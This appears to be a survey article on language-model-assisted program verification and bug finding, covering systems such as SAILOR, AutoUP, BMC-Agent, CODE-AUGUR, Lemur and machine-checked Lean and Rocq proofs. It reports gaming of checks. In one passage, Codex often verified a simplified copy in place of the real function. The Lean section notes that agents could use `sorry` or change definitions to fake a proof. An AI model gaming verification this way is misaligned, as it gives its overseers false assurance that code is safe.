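SAILOR compiles the harness and returns any errors to the model, often with a suggested repair such as the correct type of a missing field. Once the harness compiles, KLEE runs it for up to five minutes. If KLEE does not reach the suspicious line, SAILOR gives the model a list of the functions that ran, so the model can correct the driver or a stub. If KLEE reaches the line without an error, the model can adjust the inputs. If KLEE finds a memory error, it produces concrete values that trigger the error.

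After 15 unsuccessful adjustments, SAILOR classifies the location as a likely false alarm. This classification is much weaker evidence than a dismissal by Evident, because the cuts can remove the fault. For example, the overflow in `store` would disappear if the model reduced the loop in `store` to one pass.

### What a replayed crash establishes

The stubs are unchecked inputs, and SAILOR's instructions push the model towards harnesses that fail. SAILOR prompts the model to add constraints that violate the safety condition, such as `size > 16`, and the loop continues until KLEE finds an error or the turns run out. An error reported by KLEE therefore shows only that the harness contains a fault.

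SAILOR tests each hit by replaying it. It puts KLEE's concrete values into the driver, discards the stubs and links the driver to the unmodified project, compiled with AddressSanitizer. For example, the real `permitted` might reject every message longer than 16 bytes, while the stub accepts them. KLEE would then report an overflow, but the replay would not crash because the real function rejects the message.

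Replay does not correct mistakes in the driver. Suppose the program always allocates exactly `size` bytes for `out`. The overflow is then impossible in normal use, but the replay still crashes because the driver allocates 16 bytes and sets `size` to 17. SAILOR counts this as a confirmed crash because the memory error occurs inside the project's own code. Replay also cannot recover a fault that a stub or cut has hidden, because there is no hit to replay.

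A confirmed crash may also differ from the predicted one. In the Binutils example, CodeQL and KLEE pointed to a write past the end of a buffer, but the replay crashed on an out-of-bounds read about 400 lines earlier in the same function. That could be another real fault, or it could be caused by the incomplete objects in the driver.

Even so, the replay removes most of the hits. KLEE reported 1,345, of which 421 crashed on replay. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues traced 19 of the other 924 to crashes inside stubs and classed the remaining 905 as inconclusive. Some of these may be real faults. KLEE detected one SQLite fault that another method confirmed, but SAILOR's replay could not recreate the required database state.

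Replay matters more when the model is weaker. On libtiff, an image library, SAILOR with GPT-5 produced 71 hits, and the replays confirmed 14 distinct faults. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it produced 490 hits but only 12 confirmed faults. Without the replays, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have appeared to find about seven times as many faults as GPT-5.

### SAILOR's results and how far to trust the comparison

Shafiuzzaman and colleagues ran SAILOR with GPT-5, a 2025 model, on ten open-source projects with 6.8 million lines of code. CodeQL flagged 87,385 locations. The 421 confirmed crashes came from 379 distinct faults, counted by file, function and line. The model processed 2.29 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 6 million per fault.

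They compared SAILOR with several other methods, including a version of SAILOR without static analysis and a coding agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 and could read the whole project. The table shows distinct faults that crashed the unmodified project.

| Project | SAILOR | SAILOR without static analysis | Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mupdf | 141 | 0 | 0 |
| FFmpeg | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| SELinux | 62 | 0 | 6 |
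| Binutils | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| libpng | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| libtiff | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| libxml2 | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| OpenSSL | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| SQLite | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| curl | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 379 | 31 | 12 |

The difference between 379 and 12 overstates SAILOR's advantage over an agent. The agent used a newer model and had no limit on its turns, but it chose where to look and when to stop. SAILOR kept going through thousands of locations because it started a separate session for each one. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues do not report how many tokens the agent used, so the results per token are unknown. Opus 4.6 can probably also find more flaws than the agent did, since it found 500 or more serious ones in Anthropic's own test.

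The agent's 12 faults were in functions that other programs call directly, while many of SAILOR's were in internal functions that its drivers called with hand-built data. An attacker cannot call an internal function directly, and SAILOR does not establish whether an outside input could produce the same data. A fuzzer seeded with KLEE's values reproduced 251 of the 421 crashes, which is further evidence that the crashes are repeatable, but the seeds came from the same harnesses. At publication, the faults were still being disclosed to the projects, so the developers' verdicts were not yet available.

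SAILOR did worst on projects that need elaborate preparation. None of its OpenSSL harnesses compiled, because the model could not work out the library's nested types and start-up steps in the available turns. KLEE produced three hits in curl and twelve in SQLite, but the replay confirmed none of them. These three projects used 37% of all tokens.

The ablation suggests that static analysis helps a great deal, mainly by directing the model to different code. The version without it found none of the faults that the full system found. That version concentrated on parsers, which is probably why it did better on libxml2, an XML parser, while CodeQL directed SAILOR to buffer operations. The ablation also changed the amount of work, since one version had ten minutes per source file and the other had ten minutes per location.

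The evidence for repairing harnesses from error messages is stronger. When GPT-5 wrote 281 harnesses in one attempt each, 228 did not compile, and every crash from the others occurred in the harness itself. Human-written harnesses confirmed nothing either, but this is weak evidence of how well experts write harnesses, because 76 of the 86 were fuzzing harnesses that Shafiuzzaman and colleagues had converted for KLEE.

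### Harnesses for bounded model checking

Bounded model checking needs similar harnesses, but somebody also has to choose a bound for each loop, high enough to expose faults and low enough for the checker to finish. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services verified about 1,500 lines of code per person-month this way. Writing harnesses is also a bottleneck in Rust. Autoharness, which uses no language model, generates them for the Rust model checker Kani, but *HarnessLLM* (2026) notes that Autoharness cannot handle programmer-defined types.

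Amusuo, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Component-level Memory Safety Verification via Unit Proof Generation*, introduced AutoUP, which writes harnesses for CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. *AutoSOUP*, a longer paper from the same team, describes what appears to be the same system under a new name. The system makes three decisions:

1. **How much code to include.** It starts with the file that contains the chosen function and replaces calls to other files with stubs that can return any value of the right type. It can then add neighbouring files for as long as CBMC finishes within its limits.
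2. **How far to follow each loop.** Every bound starts at one. The model raises a bound only if the loop affects a memory access, and estimates the smallest value that could expose a fault. For a loop that writes one byte per pass into a 16-byte buffer, this is 17.
3. **What to assume about the surroundings.** CBMC first allows almost any input and reports many violations. For each one, the model proposes a condition that would prevent it, such as "`size` is at most 16", then examines the callers. If they all guarantee the condition, it becomes an assumption. If a caller can break it and trigger the violation, the system reports a fault.

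Ordinary code checks that each change compiles, still calls the right function and does not reduce code coverage. But the language model determines whether the callers guarantee a condition. If it misses a caller that sends 17 bytes, it adds a false assumption, and CBMC then reports that the function is safe. Each assumption is written into the harness, so an engineer can at least find and question it.

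Amusuo and colleagues put 60 known vulnerabilities back into three operating systems for embedded devices. Their system, using GPT-5.3-Codex, exposed 40. Seeker, an existing verifier that gives every loop the same bound, exposed 25, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex exposed 17. Codex received the goal and the criteria for a good harness but no method for writing one. When it could not get the real function to compile or finish, it often verified a simplified copy instead, so fewer than a third of its harnesses were valid.

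The guided approach took over two hours and $3 per function, compared with ten minutes and 80 cents for Codex. Of the 20 vulnerabilities it missed, six could not be triggered in the project's configuration. Only two were missed because of wrong assumptions about the function's surroundings. Another two were missed because CBMC reports a write only if it leaves the whole object. If a 16-byte array is part of a larger structure, CBMC does not report a write that runs past the array into the next field.

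The system also found 20 new vulnerabilities that outsiders could trigger. The developers had fixed five by publication, but they thought four of these could be exploited only if the device was already compromised.

At two hours per function, a whole codebase takes a long time. *LAFVT* (Jorgensen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) ranks functions by complexity and likely vulnerability, runs AutoUP on many of them in parallel and groups the results by severity. On the RIOT operating system, this cut the time for 192 functions from 288 hours to 30. The tool sorted 147 memory-safety violations, but the abstract does not state how many were real.

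### Checking assumptions against the callers

BMC-Agent, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Model Checking*, uses a solver to check proposed requirements on callers, a step that AutoSOUP leaves to the model. For example, if a function reads four bytes from a pointer without checking how many are available, the model first proposes that callers must supply a pointer that is not null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which the pointer leads to fewer than four bytes. If no caller can supply such a pointer, the model proposes a stricter requirement of four readable bytes. The solver then checks whether any known call could violate the new requirement, and BMC-Agent rejects the requirement if one could.

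Part of an input that would otherwise go unchecked thus becomes a proposal that the solver checks, within the limits of its query. The check covers only the calls found in the code. Other programs that can call the function may still pass a buffer that is too short, and whether that is a fault depends on what the developers promised.

BMC-Agent also tests each counterexample more thoroughly than SAILOR does. It replaces the stubs with the real code and runs CBMC again with the same inputs. It then works up the call chain, using the solver to check whether each caller could pass those values. Each step can be possible on its own even if no single run performs them all, so for the replay the model writes a program that starts at the top of the chain and has to reach the fault in one run. Finally, a model judges whether the situation could arise in the deployed system.

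For `deliver`, the replay would start with the code that creates the message. If that code always allocates enough space, the false overflow from the hand-built driver would not appear. But the replay program could still call functions in an order that the real system never uses.

In a test on VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI, CBMC produced 3,670 counterexamples for 600 functions. After grouping and checking them, BMC-Agent reported 43 possible faults. Sun and colleagues confirmed 21 of these by reading the code. They estimate the cost at $90, or 15 cents per function.

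On four of the VibeOS modules, BMC-Agent confirmed 11 faults with replay and 7 without it. Removing a filter would not normally lower the count, because a filter only removes reports. One likely reason for the drop is that the model uses the replay as evidence in its final judgement, and dismisses more real faults without that evidence.

The strongest evidence comes from Linux, where Sun and colleagues submitted 42 fixes based on BMC-Agent's findings. The maintainers had merged 14 by 23 November 2026. Most of these fixes are for drivers that handle errors incorrectly, for example by leaving a clock running after a failed start. The bugs are real, but an attacker could not use most of them.

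### Assertions for a fuzzer to break

CODE-AUGUR uses a fuzzer, not symbolic execution, to try to break the model's assertions. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) designed it to address a weakness of ordinary coding agents, which usually test the code they suspect but not the code they have judged safe, so a wrong judgement of safety goes unnoticed.

The language model first writes a threat model, which lists the inputs an attacker controls and the parts of the program that matter for security. It then reviews the code. When it judges part of the code safe, it must insert an assertion that states why.

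An ordinary fuzzer favours inputs that reach new code. If the assertion in `deliver` is `m->size <= 16`, it does not favour an input just for raising `size` from 3 to 15. CODE-AUGUR also measures how close each input comes to breaking a numerical assertion, and the fuzzer keeps inputs that get closer. An assertion often fails long before the program would crash, as with the mismatched channel numbers in Little CMS.

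When an assertion fails, the language model classifies the failure as either a fault in the program or an overly strict assertion. For a program fault, CODE-AUGUR reports the failure only if it has an input that enters where an attacker's data would. This is a higher standard than SAILOR's, because CODE-AUGUR does not count a crash in an internal function called with hand-built data. If the model classifies the assertion as too strict, it loosens the assertion. Nothing independently checks this decision, so a mistake can discard evidence of a real fault. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* identifies a related risk at the start of the process. If the threat model omits a way into the program, the analysis can miss the attack even when all the later work is correct.

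Luo and colleagues compared CODE-AUGUR with the coding agent Claude Code and with Atlantis, which won a US government competition for automated security tools. All three used the same models and had a limit of four hours and $100 per task. The table shows the combined results for two sets of open-source projects, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System | Known faults found | Other faults found | Average cost per audit |
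|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-AUGUR | 41 of 63 | 76 | $45 |
| Claude Code | 42 of 63 | 38 | $16 |
| Atlantis | 34 of 61 | 31 | $74 |

CODE-AUGUR cost nearly three times as much as Claude Code and was no better at finding the known faults. Its whole advantage came from faults that were not on the benchmark's list. Of these 76 faults, 37 came from four versions of gpsd, a program that processes data from satellite navigation receivers, so some of the 37 may be the same fault in different versions.

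The assertions seem to contribute. Of the 117 faults CODE-AUGUR found with Sonnet, the fuzzer exposed 45 by breaking assertions and 18 through ordinary crashes, and the model found the other 54 by reading the code. Without the 45, the total would be 72, below Claude Code's 80. This is not a true ablation, since a system without assertions might have used the time to find some of the same faults another way.

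With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, CODE-AUGUR found 100 faults at about $2 per audit, more than Claude Code found with Sonnet at about eight times the cost. In separate audits of seven widely used projects, it found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

An assertion can remain useful after the audit. In gpsd, the model wrote an assertion that the number of visible satellites never exceeds the 184 places in an array. More than ten receiver drivers set this number directly from incoming data, and more than ten other functions use it to step through the array. After a public report of an out-of-bounds read, the developers corrected one of those functions within a day. The crash disappeared, but the assertion kept failing because the drivers could still store too high a number.

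Five days after the report, the developers limited the number of satellites in about ten drivers, and they found further cases over the next four months. One receiver then turned out to legitimately report up to 230 satellites. The assertion had correctly matched the array's capacity, but the array was too small, so they enlarged it to 230 places.

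## Loop invariants proposed by a model and checked by a verifier

A verifier with a loop invariant does not need to limit the number of passes through the loop, whereas bounded model checking does. Invariants are also the clearest example of a checked proposal, because the verifier uses a model's suggestion only after proving it.

### Three conditions and a worked example

Consider a loop with precondition $P$, which holds before the loop starts, and goal $Q$, which should hold when it ends. The loop repeats its body $C$ for as long as its guard $B$ is true. An invariant $I$ proves the goal if it meets three conditions:

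$$P \Rightarrow I, \qquad \{I \wedge B\}\ C\ \{I\}, \qquad I \wedge \neg B \Rightarrow Q.$$

The invariant $I$ must hold when the program reaches the loop. If $I$ and the loop guard $B$ hold before a pass, $I$ must hold after it. When $B$ becomes false and the loop stops, $I$ must imply the postcondition $Q$. By induction, the first two conditions guarantee that $I$ holds after any number of passes. The three conditions do not guarantee that the loop stops, which needs a separate proof.

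The following loop should make `y` equal to twice `n`:

```c
/* n is at least 0 */
x = 0;
y = 0;
while (x < n) {
    x = x + 1;
    y = y + 2;
}
/* goal: y == 2 * n */
```

A natural first guess is $y = 2x$. It holds at the start, when both variables are 0. If it holds before a pass, the new `y` is $2x + 2 = 2(x + 1)$, which is twice the new `x`, so the pass preserves it. For the third condition, the verifier has the solver look for values that satisfy the guess and end the loop but miss the goal:

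$$y = 2x, \qquad x \ge n, \qquad y \ne 2n.$$

The solver can return $n = 0$, $x = 1$, $y = 2$. The program never reaches this state, because with $n = 0$ the loop makes no passes and `x` stays at 0. The guess $y = 2x$ is true but too weak to rule this state out, because it doesn't prevent `x` from exceeding `n`.

Adding $x \le n$ completes the proof. It holds at the start because `n` is at least 0. Each pass runs only when $x < n$ and adds 1 to `x`, so $x \le n$ still holds afterwards. When the loop stops, $x \ge n$ and $x \le n$ give $x = n$, so $y = 2x$ gives $y = 2n$. This proof assumes integers of unlimited size. In C, a 32-bit `y` would overflow once `n` passed about a billion, so a verifier that models machine integers would also need an upper limit on `n`.

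Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LimICE* that each condition produces its own kind of counterexample when it fails. If the first condition fails, the solver returns a real starting state that the guess wrongly excludes. For example, the guess $y = 2n$ excludes $n = 1$, $x = y = 0$. If the third fails, the solver returns a state that the guess should exclude, like the one above.

If the second condition fails, the solver returns a pair of states, one before a loop iteration and one after it. For example, the guess $y \le 2n$ is true throughout every real run, but the verifier rejects it because an iteration can turn $n = 1$, $x = 0$, $y = 2$ into $x = 1$, $y = 4$. The program never reaches the first state, but $y \le 2n$ alone does not exclude it. Once the verifier has proved $y = 2x$, it can rule out that state and accept $y \le 2n$. LimICE, a system by Fan and colleagues, therefore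 builds an invariant as a sequence of smaller facts, each proved with the help of the earlier ones.

### Why invariants suit a model's guesses

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop. Symbolic tools therefore search only for formulas of certain shapes, and they fail when the invariant has a different shape.

*Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) gives the example of a program that sets a 32-bit unsigned variable `x` to 0 and keeps adding 4. The goal is to prove that `x` never equals 30. This is obvious to a person, since 30 is not a multiple of 4. Yet 19 of the 24 tools in SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, failed on a similar problem. One of them was UAutomizer, the overall winner.

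A common proof method, k-induction, checks that the goal holds for the first $k$ steps, then that whenever it holds for $k$ consecutive steps, it also holds for the next. Here the second check fails for any practical $k$. With $k = 3$, for instance, the solver can start from 18 and pass through 22 and 26, all of which differ from 30, before reaching 30. The program never produces these numbers, but the goal does not rule them out, so the proof needs an auxiliary invariant that does. *ESBMC*, a 2026 survey of the verifier of that name, describes such invariants as the main bottleneck for k-induction on complex loops.

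The missing fact is `x % 4 == 0`, meaning `x` is divisible by 4. According to Wu and colleagues, tools like UAutomizer typically build formulas from the operators and values in the program, and this program does not contain `%`. GPT-4 consistently suggested the right formula.

Models also make many wrong guesses, and each one requires a call to the verifier. Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could produce correct invariants for some programs but needed several attempts. They trained a separate model to rank the candidates most likely to be correct first, which noticeably reduced the number of verifier calls. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) still reports a success rate of at most 49% in generating verified invariants.

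### Lemur: why a wrong guess cannot produce a wrong verdict

Lemur, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, was an early attempt to set out formally how a model and a verifier can share a proof. It assumes a sound verifier that can prove a property, refute it or return "unknown". Let $R$ be the program, $p$ the goal and $q$ the model's guess. Let $R_q$ be the same program, changed so that it stops as soon as $q$ is false. The rules work as follows:

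1. If the verifier cannot settle $p$, the model proposes $q$, and the verifier tries to prove $p$ for $R_q$.
2. If this succeeds, $q$ becomes the next goal, and the verifier tries to prove it for the original program $R$.
3. If $q$ is false or too weak to prove $p$, the model repairs it, or Lemur goes back and tries another guess.
4. Lemur reports success when the verifier has proved the last open goal without any assumption, and failure when the verifier refutes the original goal.

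Two facts make the verdicts reliable. Writing $\text{Inv}(R, p)$ for "$p$ holds in every run of $R$", they are

$$\text{Inv}(R, q) \wedge \text{Inv}(R_q, p) \Rightarrow \text{Inv}(R, p), \qquad \neg\,\text{Inv}(R_q, p) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{Inv}(R, p).$$

If $q$ always holds, the altered program never stops early, so a proof of $p$ for $R_q$ also proves $p$ for $R$. The alteration can only make a run stop earlier, so any violation of $p$ in $R_q$ also occurs in $R$.

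Suppose that in the example the model wrongly proposes `x % 4 == 1`. Since `x` starts at 0, the altered program stops on its first pass, before `x` can reach 30, and the verifier proves the goal. This proof is worthless on its own, but Lemur must then prove the guess for the original program, and the verifier immediately refutes it. If the model instead proposes `x % 2 == 0`, the guess is true but too weak to rule out 30, which is also even. The model can then strengthen it to `x % 4 == 0`, and the proof succeeds.

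Even a false guess can help Lemur prove the goal. If the guess's truth never changes during a run, Lemur can prove the goal once assuming the guess is true and once assuming it is false. These proofs don't show that the goal matches what the developers intended.

Wu and colleagues tested Lemur on 133 small programs with one loop each. With GPT-4, it solved 107, compared with 68 for ESBMC alone and 92 for Code2Inv, a neural network trained to find invariants. Most of the problems that only Lemur solved took at most four proposals, but one took 90.

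Wu and colleagues also selected 47 short SV-COMP programs that neither ESBMC nor UAutomizer could solve in ten minutes. Lemur solved 25 of these with a 15-minute limit, while the two verifiers solved one each. This selection guarantees a poor score for the conventional tools, so the result does not show which approach is better overall. It does show that a model from 2023 could help prove properties that two leading verifiers could not. Wu and colleagues add that Lemur did not yet offer a significant boost for complex properties of real C libraries.

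### Proven facts as a starting point

In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) studied how much a verifier can help a model small enough to run on a company's own machines. Their system, VerIbMC, works in three phases.

First, ESBMC tries to settle the program alone. If it fails, VerIbMC second generates every simple comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant, and ESBMC keeps those it can prove. With $v$ variables and $c$ constants, there are at most $6(v^2 + vc)$ comparisons, one for each pair and each of the six comparison signs. In the worked example, this search would find $x \le n$ but not $y = 2x$, which involves a multiplication. Third, the model receives the lists of proven, disproven and undecided candidates and proposes new ones.

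VerIbMC also rescues the useful parts of a wrong answer. One test program starts with `x` at 1 and `y` unknown:

```c
while (x <= 10) {
    y = 10 - x;
    x = x + 1;
}
/* goal: y < 10 */
```

Suppose the model proposes `y == 0 && (x == 1 || x + y == 11)`. ESBMC rejects the whole formula because `y` can start at any value. VerIbMC then splits it at the `&&` and tests each half. The second half is correct, since `x` is 1 before the first pass and every pass leaves `x + y` at 11. When the loop stops, `x` is at least 11, so `y` is at most 0 and the goal follows.

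The study tested five models with four strategies on 520 problems, which gives 10,400 results. One strategy gave the model symbolic help, which consists of the list of proven facts and the splitting of answers, and another left this help out. The other two added a search over several styles of reasoning. Pirzada and colleagues excluded 21 problems with unavoidable integer overflow from the totals, leaving 499.

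| Model | Without symbolic help, one run | With symbolic help, best of three runs | With symbolic help, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 307 | 342 | 336 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 328 | 352 | 350 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 380 | 382 | 381 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | 424 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 | 429 |

Llama, the weakest model, solved 35 more problems by this count, or 29 more if the average of the three runs is the fairer comparison. The strongest model gained almost nothing because it could find the simple facts by itself.

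It is also unclear how much the proven facts improved the models' guesses. ESBMC solved 75 problems using only the simple comparisons, before VerIbMC called any model, and Llama's extra problems could all be among those 75. The experiment turned on the fact list and the splitting of answers together, so its results don't show the effect of each.

Choosing a better model mattered more than choosing a better strategy. The search over reasoning styles lowered the totals in nine of ten comparisons, and cut Llama's total from 342 to 285. Adding ESBMC's concrete counterexamples to the prompt did not help either, and often made the results worse. Pirzada and colleagues suspect that the longer prompts distracted the models. When GPT-OSS-120B corrected the other models' proposals, Llama's total rose to 389 and the smaller Qwen's to 416, but using a second copy of GPT-OSS-120B to correct the first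 did not improve its total.

Without a language model, ESBMC solved 145 of the 499 problems using k-induction. CPAchecker, the best conventional verifier in the study, solved 282. On 50 problems that need nonlinear arithmetic, such as multiplying variables, CPAchecker solved 8 and VerIbMC's best configuration solved 41.

These figures suggest a large gain over the conventional tools in the study, which did not include UAutomizer. Three of the study's five problem sets, containing 316 programs in total, come from earlier work on invariants. VerIbMC's best configuration solved 305 of these programs and CPAchecker solved 198. *InvBench* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that UAutomizer solved 299 of what appears to be the same collection within ten seconds. The settings may have differed, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but on these programs most of the apparent gain disappears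 when UAutomizer is the baseline.

The results for LimICE need the same caution. LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear problems and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones, at least 86 more linear and 27 more nonlinear problems than the best systems without a language model. But those systems were other invariant learners, not general verifiers such as UAutomizer, and 313 of the linear problems came from the same earlier collection.

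All the problems in the ESBMC study are public, so the models may have been trained on some of the answers. The evaluation also did not check for overflow, so the invariants are proved only for a simplified version of C. In each configuration, up to 14 of the solved problems counted only because ESBMC treated integers as unlimited in size.

### Whether the invariants save time

A correct invariant can be useless. For example, "1 equals 1" is true on every pass of every loop but doesn't help prove anything about the program. Even a strong invariant helps only if it lets the verifier finish sooner or prove something it could not prove before.

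Wei and colleagues designed InvBench to measure whether a model's invariants speed up verification. For each program, a model proposes one invariant, and UAutomizer checks in parallel whether the invariant is correct and whether the property being verified follows from it. They compared the total time, including the model's, with UAutomizer's time alone. The first version had 113 easy problems, which UAutomizer solves within 30 seconds, and 113 hard ones, which take it between 30 seconds and ten minutes.

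OpenAI's o3 did best on the easy problems. Its invariants were correct for 40% of them and saved time on 28%, but the average speedup across all problems was 1.09 times. On the hard problems, 29% of its invariants were correct and none saved time. Three of the seven models tested each sped up one hard problem, in one case by a factor of 30.

Lemur and two other systems that combine a model with a verifier also did worse than UAutomizer on the hard problems. Within ten minutes, Lemur solved 73 of the 113. UAutomizer solved all of them, but only because Wei and colleagues had chosen problems it could solve. They also sampled 50 programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes, and Lemur solved 12. This result is better evidence of a real gain than Lemur's results on its original 47 problems, because Lemur's developers did not pick the sample.

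Newer models save more time but still rarely help the verifier solve problems it couldn't solve alone. In a later version of the benchmark, renamed Quokka, invariants from GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved within 60 seconds by 21, but the number solved within 500 seconds by only one. With ESBMC as the verifier, the gains were 30 and one. The model took about a second per invariant, so the verifier took nearly all the time.

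In *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026) timed models on 123 harder cases from InvBench. They ran UAutomizer unaided, in parallel with the two checks, and took whichever answer came first. They also trained small models on invariants that UAutomizer had produced and another model had simplified. In one case, simplification turned a list of 21 alternatives into the single equation $5x + 3y = 300$, which halved the verification time.

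| Source of the invariant | Correct | Saved time | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UAutomizer alone) | – | – | 193 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 37% | 163 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 27% | 168 s |
| Qwen3 14B, before training | 36% | 14% | 184 s |
| Qwen3 14B, after training | 43% | 18% | 163 s |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 23% | 11% | 186 s |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 44% | 25% | 166 s |

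With GPT-5.2, the average time fell by 15%. Nearly two-thirds of the cases got no faster, but the rest sped up by a factor of almost 11 on average. UAutomizer alone had run out of time on 20 of the cases, and GPT-5.2's invariants resolved only two or three of these per run. The small trained models matched GPT-5.2 on average time, although their invariants were correct much less often. Training on UAutomizer's raw invariants worked less well and made the models produce more malformed answers.

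The measurement favours the models because the ordinary run continues in the background, so a bad invariant can never make the recorded time longer than UAutomizer's own. The 15% saving is in waiting time, not computing time, since up to three verifier runs take place at once instead of one.

Better guesses would remove only some of the remaining failures. In the Quokka tests, the solver refuted 56 of GPT-5.2's invariants, but in another 490 cases at least one of the two checks ran out of time. In one of these cases, the program had two counters that start at 0 and rise by 1 on each pass, and it also contained high powers of one of them. The model correctly proposed that the counters are always equal, but UAutomizer could not prove it in time.

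In another case, the goal was $y^2 - 2x + y = 0$ and the model proposed the invariant $x = y(y+1)/2$. This is the same equation rearranged, so proving it is no easier than proving the goal. A useful invariant has to break the problem into simpler parts, and models do not always find one.

Even good invariants have a limited effect on speed. Wei and colleagues took 100 training problems and gave UAutomizer the invariants it had previously found for them. It finished 1.86 times as fast on average, because it no longer had to search for the invariants but still had to prove them. A larger speedup would require a faster verifier or invariants that are easier to prove than the verifier's own, as in the simplified example.

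## Machine-checked proofs of existing programs

The user of a program verifier supplies invariants, and an SMT solver does the rest of the proof. According to a 2026 presentation from the Lean project, solver-based proofs were too brittle for whole programs because minor edits to the code could break them. A proof assistant allows a proof to be as long as the program requires, but someone has to write it.

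The 200,000-line proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years, or one person-year per 10,000 lines. AI agents have since produced much larger proofs, each within weeks. At the seL4 rate, a proof that Google DeepMind published in November 2026 would have taken 650 person-years, and the proofs that Anthropic announced in October would have taken about 18,000.

Line counts exaggerate the gain, since nobody has to read these proofs and an agent has little reason to keep them short. The seL4 team also proved a stronger property, that the kernel meets its specification, while most of Anthropic's proofs only rule out crashes and similar errors.

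### How an agent builds a proof

The doubling loop from the previous section adds 2 to `y` on each of `n` passes. In Lean, the loop and the goal look like this:

```lean
def loop : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     y => y
  | n + 1, y => loop n (y + 2)

theorem loop_doubles (n : Nat) : loop n 0 = 2 * n
```

`loop n y` makes `n` passes starting from the value `y`. The theorem states that `n` passes starting from 0 give twice `n`.

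An agent would probably try induction first. It proves the goal for `n` = 0, then tries to show that if the goal holds for some `n`, it also holds for `n + 1`. Lean accepts the first part. For the second, it reports what the agent may use and, after the symbol `⊢`, what remains to prove:

```
ih : loop n 0 = 2 * n
⊢ loop n 2 = 2 * (n + 1)
```

The agent is stuck, because the assumption covers runs that start from 0 and the goal concerns a run that starts from 2. The theorem is true but too weak to support its own proof, like the invariant $y = 2x$ earlier. The remedy is a lemma, an auxiliary theorem, that covers every starting value:

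```lean
theorem loop_adds (n : Nat) : ∀ y, loop n y = y + 2 * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => intro y; simp [loop]
  | succ n ih =>
      intro y
      have h := ih (y + 2)
      simp only [loop]
      omega

theorem loop_doubles (n : Nat) : loop n 0 = 2 * n := by
  simp [loop_adds]
```

The assumption `ih` now holds for any starting value, so the agent can apply it to `y + 2`. The command `omega` proves the remaining arithmetic, and the original theorem follows by setting `y` to 0.

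An agent working on a real program repeatedly states a goal, tries a step, reads the error, and either corrects the step or splits the goal into lemmas. Each function needs a lemma about what it does to memory, and each loop needs an invariant. Several agents can work in parallel, because one agent can use a lemma before another has proved it. Lean allows this with the placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for any missing proof.

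The placeholder also gives an agent an easy way to cheat, because Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) and its kernel accepts theorems that depend on axioms. An agent could also change the definition of `loop` or prove an easier theorem instead. Whoever runs the agents therefore has to check that the theorem statement and definitions match the approved ones and that the proof uses no unexpected axioms.

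### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Before an agent can prove anything about an existing library, somebody has to decide what to prove. Anthropic and the startup Theorem took their statements from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously runs fuzzers on open-source libraries, using small test functions that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. A fuzz test for `store`, the function from the start that copies `n` bytes into a 16-byte buffer, might be:

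```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    store((const char *)data, (int)size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer tries one input after another, but a theorem can cover all of them at once. If $B$ is the compiled test program and $d$ an input, the theorem has roughly this form:

$$\forall d:\quad |d| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; B \text{ exits normally on } d.$$

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

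Deriving the theorems from existing fuzz tests avoids a weakness of systems such as SAILOR, where the model writes the harness and can accidentally exclude the fault. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) describes the conversion of the tests into specifications as automatic. Claude then had to prove the resulting theorems.

The theorems concern compiled code for RISC-V, a processor design with a small instruction set. The mathematical definition that such a proof needs is hard to write for C, because the language leaves the result of many operations undefined. A processor instruction is much simpler. For example, `addi r, s, k` adds the constant $k$ to register $s$ and stores the result in register $r$. If a register has $w$ bits and $pc$ is the address of the current instruction, the definition is

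$$r' = (s + k) \bmod 2^w, \qquad pc' = pc + 4,$$

with everything else unchanged. A proof about machine code also covers any mistakes the compiler made, so the compiler drops out of the trusted base. As OpenNET notes, developers do not have to rewrite their libraries in a language designed for verification either.

The disadvantage is that the proofs are long, because machine code has no named variables or arrays. A proof about `store` must first establish which addresses belong to `buf`. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary (a compiled program file) of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq.

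### How a stuck proof exposes a bug

Suppose Claude tries to prove the theorem for the original, faulty `store`. The proof has to show that every write stays inside `buf`, which means that `i` is less than 16. Inside the loop, the available facts are

$$0 \le i < n, \qquad n < 64{,}000{,}000.$$

These facts do not imply $i < 16$. They allow $i = 16$ and $n = 17$, which suggests trying a 17-byte input.

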